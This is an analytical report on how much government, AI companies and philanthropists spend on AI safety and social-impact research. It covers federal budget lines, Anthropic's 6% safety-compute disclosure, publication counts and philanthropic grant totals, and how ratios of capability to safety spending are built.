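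The budget's notes on changes above $10 million describe some safety spending. For 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration requested $30 million to start building computing infrastructure for attacking and defending AI systems in tests. DARPA's AI funding was due to fall by $32.8 million as several programmes ended, including Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops methods of testing AI, requested $84.8 million in the main AI line, about twice its 2024 amount, but received an estimated $47.1 million, according to the next edition of the budget. The notes leave out steady programmes and small changes, so they can't be used to calculate total safety spending.

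Funding for the National AI Research Institutes fell 42%, from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024. The NSF leads this programme, which supports university-based research centres, many of them devoted to fields such as farming or education. About two-thirds of the drop came from the Department of Agriculture's research institute, whose contribution fell from $40 million to $8 million. The NSF's contribution fell from $64.4 million to $52.3 million. The 2025 request was $72.3 million, only slightly more than in 2024. Grants that cover several years can make annual totals jump, so one year's fall is weak evidence of a change in policy.

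### The 2026 request and after

NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists a request of $2.8 billion for AI research in 2026, about $500 million less than the previous administration requested for 2025. Bateyko and Levy, whose study of grant notices is discussed below, note that a national commission had proposed $32 billion for non-defence AI research by 2026. The request is less than a tenth of that, even though it includes defence research.

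AI fared better than most other computing research:

| Category (all research, whether or not it concerns AI) | 2025 estimate ($ million) | 2026 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (the main line) | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 | −22% |
| Electronics | 905.5 | 1,071.3 | +18% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 833.8 | 502.9 | −40% |
| Human interaction with computers | 715.4 | 367.0 | −49% |
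| Education and workforce | 327.9 | 151.0 | −54% |
| All 12 categories | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 | −33% |

The request proposed some of its deepest cuts in the categories most closely concerned with people. It also included no computing research money for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which had an estimated $8.1 million in the main AI line in 2025. These figures don't measure social-impact research directly, and much of the work on human interaction aims to build better interfaces. But if social-impact projects are mostly in these categories, the request would have cut them more deeply than capability research.

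The 2026 figures are budget requests, and NITRD warns that they may differ from what agencies spend after Congress passes full-year appropriations.

The figures for past years change between editions too. The main AI line for 2024 was $1,789 million in the 2024 edition and is $2,237 million in the 2026 edition, an increase of 25%. Supplementary funds explain less than a fifth of the difference. The NSF's entry alone rose from $400.1 million to $550 million. Agencies presumably revised their budgets or reclassified projects, and a revision of nearly $450 million could easily hide any plausible change in safety funding.

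The NSF's own budget chapter shows its AI funding rising by 3% between 2024 and the 2026 request, while NITRD's main AI line for the agency falls by 25% over the same period. Part of the discrepancy may be relabelling, because the NSF's total includes funding that overlaps with other topics.

"Security and resilience of AI systems" is one of six focus areas in the AI part of the 2026 supplement. Under this heading, NITRD lists research on interpretability, controllability and steerability, all of which are central to AI safety. Another focus area, on human-AI collaboration, mentions reducing AI's risks and empowering workers. Ethical, legal and societal implications no longer have their own heading. None of the six focus areas has a budget figure.

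For 2027, the White House proposed spending $1.2 billion on AI supercomputers and cutting non-defence R&D by 10% (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). Supercomputers can support both safety and capability research, but they do little for social-impact or governance research. Government R&D budgets fell by more than 5% in real terms in 2025 across the nine countries that had reported, and by 7.9% in the United States (OECD, 2026). When the total budget is shrinking, increasing funding for safety or social-impact research requires cuts elsewhere.

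### Cancelled grants at the NSF

In April 2025 the NSF began to cancel grants it had already awarded, saying they no longer matched its priorities. It specifically mentioned grants on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. By mid-May it had canceled more than a thousand grants.

Citing freedom of speech, the agency said it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe on Americans' constitutional rights by promoting a preferred view in public debates. This policy followed an executive order by President Trump against government censorship.

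Critics replied that studying how false claims spread does not censor anyone, and that expert reviewers had already judged these projects worth funding. Sixteen states sued the agency in May 2025, arguing, among other things, that it could not abandon goals Congress had written into law, such as widening participation in science.

The number of cancelled grants that concerned AI is unknown. Misinformation research counts as social-impact research when it deals with AI, for instance by studying faked videos or the algorithms that choose what people see, but much of it concerns older media, psychology or public health. Many of the other cancelled grants were meant to bring more women and minorities into science and had no direct connection with AI. The cancellations clearly reduced funding for one area of social-impact research, but the reduction can't be expressed as a percentage of AI funding.

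The division of public money can change quickly for political reasons. A yearly average of past grants would miss such a change because it would still include projects that an agency had stopped funding.

### AI in grants for other purposes

Budgets and grant databases can also miss AI altogether when an agency funds it as a means to some other end. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, looked for such cases in US agencies' notices inviting grant applications. They collected 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024 and searched the full texts for terms such as "machine learning". They read the 633 matches and found 407 relevant.

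| How the notice treats AI | Notices |
|---|---|
| As a research subject | 124 |
| As a suggested tool for reaching the grant's goals | 109 |
| As a subject for education or professional training | 108 |
| As a product to build or use | 60 |
| As an opportunity to work with industry | 6 |

More than a quarter of the notices only suggest AI as a tool. One from the Centers for Disease Control proposes machine learning for identifying spina bifida, and one from the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposes it for finding tenants at risk of eviction. Bateyko and Levy found that the notices' short summaries and the related spending records often don't mention AI, and they conclude that federal funding of AI is larger than official records suggest.

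Grant records can miss spending on AI. The housing department gave local public housing officials money for security cameras to reduce crime. Some officials used the cameras' facial recognition to track tenants and the recordings to justify evictions. The grant's rules did not forbid this, though the department later banned automated surveillance in future grants. A record of that grant would show money for crime prevention, but not that it had paid for AI or that anyone ought to study the effects.

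Research on such effects appears only rarely in the notices. In 2023 the National Endowment for the Humanities offered grants for studying the ethics of AI, and in 2024 the State Department offered one for reducing the risk that AI helps people design dangerous chemicals. Only nine of the 407 notices set rules or judging criteria specifically for AI. In one of these, on water pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning. Such conditions let agencies govern AI through grants at almost no cost, but they produce no research.

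The 407 notices can't be converted into a share of funding. A notice may lead to one grant or dozens, and an applicant can ignore a suggestion to use AI. The collection also leaves out defence agencies and has no notices from the NSF or the NIH, probably because they post them elsewhere. Those two agencies fund most of the basic research. The study is therefore better evidence of what the usual records miss than of how government divides its AI research money.

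### Why contracts are a poor guide to research

Contract figures look larger than any of these budgets. In an analysis for the Brookings Institution, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the contracts' potential value of $91.8 billion.

Federal contracts mostly buy goods and services, though some pay for research. A contract to run software at an army base counts in full if its description contains "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and grants for university laboratories are not counted. The contract figures therefore do not show that nearly all federal AI research is military.

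The headline amount is potential value, the most the government could pay if it used the contracts in full. By March 2026 the government had committed $7.2 billion over two and a half years, about 8% of that maximum. A few very large agreements can make up most of such a total, and the Defense Department's share was much lower when measured by number of contracts, at 76%.

Defence bodies, by comparison, accounted for 24% of AI funding in the 2024 federal research budget. The difference between contract share and research budget share is even greater for health. The Department of Health and Human Services held AI contracts with a potential value of $138 million, or 0.15% of the Brookings total. The NIH, part of that department, had $1,060 million for AI research in 2024 alone, or 36% of the federal AI research budget.

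## Spending and research inside AI companies

Company accounts don't separate safety from other research, so few figures are available. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety accounted for 6% of its AI R&D computing during one week of July. The usefulness of this figure depends on what Anthropic counted.

### What the 6% covers

Anthropic released the figure days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. According to Wheatley, the company also explained its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if a slowdown happens. The figure therefore comes from an effort to track and perhaps limit AI development, and its counting rules suit that purpose better than they suit a survey of safety work.

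IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, explains why Anthropic calls the 6% conservative. The company did not count work that improves both capabilities and safety as safety research. If a tenth of Anthropic's R&D computing served both purposes, for example, counting all of it as safety research would raise the share from 6% to 16%, and counting half would raise it to 11%.

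The figure also leaves out the computing used to run the classifiers that monitor customer traffic, so it does not measure the share of Anthropic's computing that goes to making its products safe.

Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so safety's share of the company's researchers could be quite different from its share of computing.

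Press accounts disagree about a second figure in the disclosure, 12%. IT之家 interprets it as safety's share of the computing used for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI systems carry out. That would be twice safety's share of the computing for Anthropic's research overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all R&D computing that goes to AI-driven research on any subject, not just safety.

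The EconoTimes reading fits better with one of the measures Anthropic discussed, a limit on the share of computing available to AI research agents, because enforcing that limit would require knowing the share. This doesn't settle the matter, so it would be unwise to quote 12% as a safety figure. Both accounts give the same 6% figure.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measurements like this one. An early example of such access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.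 An outside check of the 6% under similar terms might confirm the number without letting readers see which projects were counted as safety.

### What 6% might be worth in dollars

Anthropic gave a percentage rather than an amount. Three numbers are enough for a rough conversion:

safety computing in dollars = *C* × *r* × *s*

Here *C* is the company's total spending on computing, *r* is the share of computing that goes to R&D, and *s* is safety's share of that R&D computing, or 0.06. Only *s* comes from Anthropic's disclosure. The rest of the calculation depends on these assumptions:

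1. Anthropic spent $6 billion on computing per quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that the company would double its spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. The July week fell in the third quarter, when spending may have been higher.
2. R&D used between 30% and 70% of the computing, and serving customers used most of the rest. This is a guess. In an invented example of a company disclosure, Dean and Larsen give R&D 68%. Anthropic's share may be lower, because its sales were growing extremely fast and customers' requests use computing too.
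3. An hour of computing costs the same whether it goes to research or to customers.
4. The week of 13 to 20 July was typical of the year.

| R&D's share of computing | R&D computing per week | Safety research per week | Safety research per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $138 million | $8 million | $430 million |
| 50% | $231 million | $14 million | $720 million |
| 70% | $323 million | $19 million | $1,010 million |

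In the middle case, computing for Anthropic's safety research would cost slightly more each week than the $12.4 million that the NSF's social science directorate had for AI in all of 2024. The rest of Anthropic's R&D, including mixed-purpose work, would use about $11.3 billion a year. A small percentage can therefore still be a large amount of money by the standards of public research, which is one reason people form such different impressions of the same disclosure.

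The 6% figure covers computing but not salaries. Suppose, for illustration, that pay made up a quarter of a company's research budget and computing the rest, and that safety researchers earned 15% of the pay. Safety would then get 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 6%, or about 8% of the budget. As long as computing is the larger cost, even a generous estimate of safety researchers' share of pay would keep the total fairly close to 6%.

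### Figures from other developers

Epoch AI's account of the other large developers contains several estimates of how much computing they have, but none of how much goes to safety:

| Developer | What Epoch AI reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to press reports, and a planned $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to its president's testimony | Safety's share of research |
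| Google DeepMind | About half of Google's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, according to Google | How the other half divides between DeepMind and uses such as recommending videos |
| Meta | A roughly even split in mid-2025 between frontier AI and systems that choose posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates | The split after Meta turned sharply toward frontier AI late that year |

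In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing to safety, but the pledge does not show how much it actually used. Applying Anthropic's 6% to OpenAI would be a guess. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion went to R&D, each percentage point of error in its share of research computing would amount to $250 million.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide computing between AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. In Dean and Larsen's version, each company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computing each used, so that readers could judge whether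 projects labelled as safety deserved the label.

Such reports would still measure capability research better than safety research. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error is tolerable for a capability share of about 60%, but it is as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if the boundary between safety and capability research proves too hard to enforce, regulators could stop exempting narrow safety work from the capability total. That would simplify enforcement, but the reports would no longer show a separate figure for safety.

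### What companies publish

Company publications cover more developers and more years than Anthropic's single week. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to help identify papers on safety and reliability, a broad class that runs from training methods to the effects of products already in use.

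Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This prevents a company from getting full credit for a paper when it employs only one of many authors.

| After adjusting for authorship | Five companies | Six universities |
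|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 255 | 438 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety and reliability share | 17% | 12% |
| Citations to all generative AI papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |

Safety research makes up a larger share of the companies' published work than of the universities'. The adjustment makes little difference to this result. If every paper were counted in full for each group, the shares would be about 15% for the companies and 12% for the universities. However, the sample is biased because the team did not collect papers from Meta's website and because six elite universities do not represent academic research in general well.

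A 17% share of papers is also hard to reconcile with a 6% share of computing at a company known for its interest in safety. Part of the gap comes from the broader definition, which includes reliability, and part arises because much safety work needs little computing. Capability research that companies keep private probably accounts for some of the rest.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of three companies' published research that is about safety. Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model read only the titles and estimated the probability that each item was about safety. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's share over time. The share fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

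The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, but it may not be real. One reader pointed out that the count had missed many safety posts that Anthropic puts on a separate alignment blog. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share, and that the companies leave most of their research on making language models more capable unpublished. Finke had already warned that a blog post and a paper are not equal units and that the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do. These problems make the counts a poor basis for ranking the companies.

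### Which safety subjects companies choose

Totals also don't show what kind of safety research companies do. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024 and assigned each to the research approach that fitted it best.

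| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even about work that people struggle to assess | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improve a model's worst behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
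| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and inhibit attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do some dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of deceptive AI and test remedies on them | 1 | 1% |
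| Multi-agent safety | Reduce the risks when AI systems interact | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% |

Because companies may keep some safety research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each approach would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does well by these criteria, since it makes chatbots more useful and less likely to damage a company's reputation by insulting someone. Rules that require companies to explain automated decisions could encourage interpretability research.

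Delaney and colleagues singled out model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as subjects with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives. They expected these subjects to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities supported them. Companies probably have little incentive to study model organisms because a model deliberately trained to deceive people has no customers. In multi-agent safety, each company can blame the other when their systems interact badly, and the formal proofs used in safety by design are still far from applicable to the systems companies now sell. Research on controlling untrusted AIs also had no papers but was not on the list, so a low count alone was not enough to qualify.

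The count of papers at three machine learning conferences, described earlier, gives some idea of whether this pattern is limited to companies. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 28% concerned interpretability and 13% adversarial robustness, close to the companies' 24% and 13%. Alignment training and scalable oversight, which together roughly match "enhancing human feedback", made up 27%, compared with 39% at the companies. Five papers covered model organisms, and 45, or about 2%, covered multi-agent safety. The definitions and years differ, and company researchers also publish at these conferences. Still, the wider field seems to prefer many of the same subjects, so corporate incentives can't fully explain the gaps, and some approaches may be harder to turn into papers.

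Delaney and colleagues' definition of safe AI development excludes bias, misinformation and other effects on society. Strauss and colleagues looked for such effects by searching titles and abstracts for words that indicate high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and copyright. By this rough measure, only 4% of company papers covered these topics. They also found that company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, and that only academic researchers were still paying attention to ethics and bias.

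### How industry may narrow the research agenda

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies now have too much influence over what AI researchers study, partly because frontier models need more computing than universities can usually afford, and companies use that computing to attract researchers. Epoch AI reports that when Meta was recruiting for its new frontier lab in 2025, it offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

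In the adjusted figures above, company papers also average more than three times as many citations as university papers. If researchers build on the work they cite, the companies' choice of subjects will affect research well beyond the companies themselves. Google DeepMind alone accounts for 58% of the company citations, though, so this influence is unevenly spread among companies. Citations may also be concentrated on a few famous models and methods that other researchers would have used regardless of who funded them.

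Strauss and colleagues think companies often don't want to study what society most needs to know, which makes the companies' influence matter more. A company that shows its chatbot is addictive may lose customers, invite regulation or help people who are suing it. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, faces lawsuits alleging that its bots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. Developers had also faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits by the time of the study. A lawyer might well advise a company facing such lawsuits not to publish a careful study of its own product.

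Outsiders have trouble filling the gap because companies hold the evidence. Only a developer can see how its models respond to millions of users, which safety incidents staff have reported, what data it used for fine-tuning and how its models performed in internal tests. Academics can sometimes get access through a partnership, but Strauss and colleagues say these arrangements usually let the company decide what gets published. A university researcher may then choose another subject, which affects the research agenda much as if a company had refused to fund the work.

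The study's own figures give some support to this last point. They show that 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses, compared with 4% of company papers. Universities have no product to protect, so the gap should be much wider if company incentives were the main obstacle. Lack of data would explain why both figures are low, but so would a general preference among computer scientists for problems they can study with a public benchmark. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

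The main argument in the companies' favour is that they are closest to the systems and can do safety research that others can't. They can test a model before release, change how they train it, and see at once whether a safeguard annoys customers. Delaney and colleagues chose to study the three companies partly because developers of the most advanced AI are especially well placed to do this research. All three were also founded partly to reduce large-scale risks, but Delaney and colleagues left such values out of their analysis because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes rose.

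Companies can also pay for experiments on a scale that few others could match. Under the middle dollar estimate, Anthropic's safety computing would cover the $12,000 allowances of 60,000 MATS fellows. A university would struggle to replace that computing. Taking safety research away from companies, or shaming them into hiding it, could leave society with less of the research that needs the largest models.

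This reply is strongest for work on the models themselves, such as alignment training or tests of dangerous abilities, and much weaker for research on how the models affect users. A company's access to its own system helps society understand those effects only if the company studies them and publishes what it finds. For example, Anthropic's Clio, a tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered people who used Anthropic's own app but left out the businesses that build products on its models, according to Strauss and colleagues.

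Delaney and colleagues suggest that outside funders take companies' likely research as given, avoid duplicating it, and back different approaches in case the companies' approaches fail. This advice is hard to apply to interpretability. Universities can do much of that research without the largest models, which makes it a natural subject for outside funding, but it was already the second most common subject in the companies' papers.

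## Philanthropic grants and the ratios drawn from them

Philanthropic funding for AI safety, the most clearly labelled of the three sources, rose from about $9 million in 2017 to more than $500 million in 2025. Many of the larger sums people now quote include money that donors only expect to give.

### Growth since 2017

The $9 million estimate came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of time and money do the most good. The movement's donors have provided much of the philanthropic funding for AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the same movement, estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, gave about $73 million in 2022 and $46 million in 2023. Grants that cover several years may explain the drop.

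Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from Manifund, a platform that also funds small projects, puts Coefficient's safety giving at $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Part of the rise since 2023 probably comes from a broader count, because the $409 million includes $85 million from a general fund for global catastrophic risks. But Coefficient's fund for advanced AI alone gave $324 million, about seven times the 2023 figure.

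### Adding up the digest

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Planned spending on catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it planned to give in all its fields |
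| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mostly extrapolation |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

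Some dollars may be counted in two rows. Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient's money, is also paying $29 million of SFF's 2026 grants and about $5 million of Lightcone's first round. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation and one of the four smaller funders, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. If every overlap that Manifund mentions were a double count, and all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient, removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by about $50 million, or less than 3%.

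The guesses about undocumented grants matter far more. By November, Coefficient's public lists showed $287 million of 2026 grants from the two funds. The lists omitted at least three large grants worth about $240 million in total, one of which covers two years. Even with those included, nearly half of the expected $1 billion was undocumented. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November.

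The 2025 column, by contrast, is probably too low, because it leaves out Coefficient's unpublished grants and has no figure for Astralis, which deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. About $570 million is therefore a reasonable low estimate for 2025. The 2026 total will probably fall between $1 billion and $2 billion, but no one can confidently give a narrower range.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database that by November 2026 listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. If the digest's figures for 2025 and 2026 are right, those two years could account for up to $2.4 billion of that, leaving at least $1.1 billion for earlier years. That is plausible, since Open Philanthropy had given roughly $336 million to AI safety by about the end of 2023.

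Trace is a weak check on the digest, however, because Manifund compiles both and uses some of the same guesses in each. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of Trace's cause labels and that some fund totals are its own best guesses. The two sources also sometimes differ, as with AISTOF's giving in 2026, which is $25 million in Trace but forecast at $40 million in the digest.

### Research, advocacy, training and elections

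The digest has no column for research, and much of the money it lists pays for other things. The $10 million from Schmidt Sciences in 2025 is among the clearest examples of research funding, because it went to 27 mostly academic projects. Most large grants are harder to classify. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, announced more than $30 million of commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It plans to spend the money on research and "field-building", which means attracting and training people to work on AI safety. Coefficient also combines technical safety, security and field-building in a single figure, $351 million for 2025.

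BlueDot's grants mostly support people rather than pay for research findings. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 small grants averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people changing careers. Some of these people will go on to do research, but a count of research funding should not include the cost of their career change, just as it does not include university tuition.

Governance research is hard to separate from advocacy. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, invites "researchers, writers, builders and conveners" to work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. A legal analysis funded by this call would be governance research, but a conference for ministers would not. Some grants are even further from research. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks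 from advanced AI, gave $1 million of its $7.08 million in 2025 grants to HITRECORD, a creative media company.

Election spending should not be counted on either side of a comparison of research funding. Safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on American candidates in the 2026 election cycle, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much AI regulation, started with more than $100 million but had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). These sums may well affect which laws pass, and so how much safety work companies have to do, but counting them as safety funding would inflate the research total.

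### Philanthropy for public-interest AI

A different group of foundations funds most of the philanthropic work on how AI affects workers, schools and democracy. They tend to call this work "public-interest AI", a label that covers social-impact research, governance research, AI for social good and a good deal of advocacy.

In November 2023, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, committed more than $200 million to work of this kind. Their aims included protecting democratic rights, helping workers adapt to AI and holding its developers to account. In October 2025, a ten-member coalition called Humanity AI, which includes the same three foundations, pledged $500 million over five years. Its five focus areas are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. Part of the money goes through a shared fund, and members grant the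 rest themselves.

The pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the digest's safety funders gave in 2025. Adding the earlier $200 million to the $500 million could count some grants twice, since several foundations made both commitments. It is also unclear how much of the $500 million is new money, because these foundations were already funding work on technology and society.

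Current AI is an international partnership launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with an initial commitment of $400 million and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Its money comes from governments and companies as well as foundations, so only part is philanthropic. It aims to open up high-quality data in fields such as health and education, support open-source AI tools, and make AI systems more accountable. The first two aims mostly involve building datasets and tools, and some of that work, such as a speech dataset for a neglected language, would count as capability research.

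Pledges like these can far exceed payments. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes but had paid out nearly $200 million, or about a quarter. Applying that fraction to Humanity AI or Current AI would be a guess, but their pledges of $500 million and $400 million are not comparable to grants already made. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation offers a better comparison. It awarded more than $70 million in 2024, largely for using AI and data on problems such as health and climate change. That makes it a large funder of AI for social good, though not necessarily of research into the harm AI does.

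The two groups of funders partly overlap. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI but also gave $450,000 for meetings at which scientists from different countries discuss AI risks, according to its grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Schmidt Sciences appears in the safety digest but puts more of its AI money into broadly beneficial AI and faster capability progress than into safety. Assigning each foundation to a single group would therefore misclassify some of its funding.

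### How to get almost any ratio

People often sum up the imbalance as a ratio of capability spending to safety spending, but that ratio depends heavily on which spending they count in each category.

Safety philanthropy is expected to total $1.85 billion in 2026. The middle estimate for Anthropic's R&D computing was about $12 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing, and if half of that went to R&D, its $25 billion would bring the two companies' total to about $37 billion, or 20 times the philanthropic total.

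The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) cites $650 billion of data-centre investment announced by the four biggest platform companies, which is about 350 times the same $1.85 billion. Using the 2025 philanthropic total instead, because it is better documented, would give a ratio of 1,150 to 1.

Both of these comparisons leave out the safety research that companies do themselves. Let *R* be company R&D computing, *s* the share of it that goes to safety, and *P* philanthropic safety funding. Then:

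ratio = (1 − *s*)*R* / (*sR* + *P*)

If Anthropic's 6% held for OpenAI too, the two companies would add $2.2 billion to the safety side.

| Capability side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $650 billion of data-centre investment | $566 million of grants in 2025 | about 1,150 to 1 |
| $650 billion of data-centre investment | $1.85 billion of grants expected in 2026 | about 350 to 1 |
| $37 billion of R&D computing at two companies | $1.85 billion of grants expected in 2026 | 20 to 1 |
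| $34.8 billion of the same computing, without safety | $4.1 billion of grants and company safety research | 8.5 to 1 |

The last of the four versions is the fairest, because it groups together all the safety work that could be found and leaves out buildings that mostly serve customers. It is still rough, and it omits salaries, government research, and the other large developers. The ratio would rise to 11 to 1 if only half of the philanthropic money paid for research, or to 14 to 1 if companies spent 2% of their R&D computing on safety rather than 6%. Adding more companies that spend 6% would push it towards 94 to 6, or nearly 16 to 1, because philanthropy would become a smaller part of the total.

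A ratio for social-impact research would look far worse, because Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is 1/370 of the same $37 billion. But the comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, since such research needs little computing.

### Weiss-Blatt's map of the funding network

Critics of the safety movement add up the same grants but complain that there is too much money. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, published a map of nearly $3 billion in funding for organisations concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Weiss-Blatt presents the map as evidence of a large and concentrated network.

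A year earlier, when Fortune (2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's research, the figure was more than $1 billion. Weiss-Blatt traced much of that money to a few donors: Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The digest supports the claim that funding is concentrated. Coefficient gave 72% of the 2025 total and accounts for 54% of the money expected in 2026. SFF, Tallinn's main funding vehicle, also got almost half of its 2026 money from Moskovitz, so two apparently separate funders overlap.

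The claim about size is harder to assess because the map mixes past grants with projections. Adding the digest's two columns in the same way gives $2.4 billion, but more than three-quarters of that is money funders were expected to give in 2026. A reader could easily mistake the total for money that campaigners already have. The total is also a poor measure of influence unless it separates grants for interpretability research from grants for lobbying.

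Other critics use much larger figures. The Bull Moose Project, an American political group, claimed in a report that a network around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The $5.9 billion probably includes grants for other causes, since it is far more than the $3.5 billion Trace has found from all AI safety funders. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, an article on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the New York Post's account of the report deceptive.

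Coefficient Giving also funds many other causes. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion of giving in 2025, so its AI safety grants made up at most about 40% of that total. In November 2026, Coefficient increased its commitments to health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, bringing them to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, according to Reid (2026).

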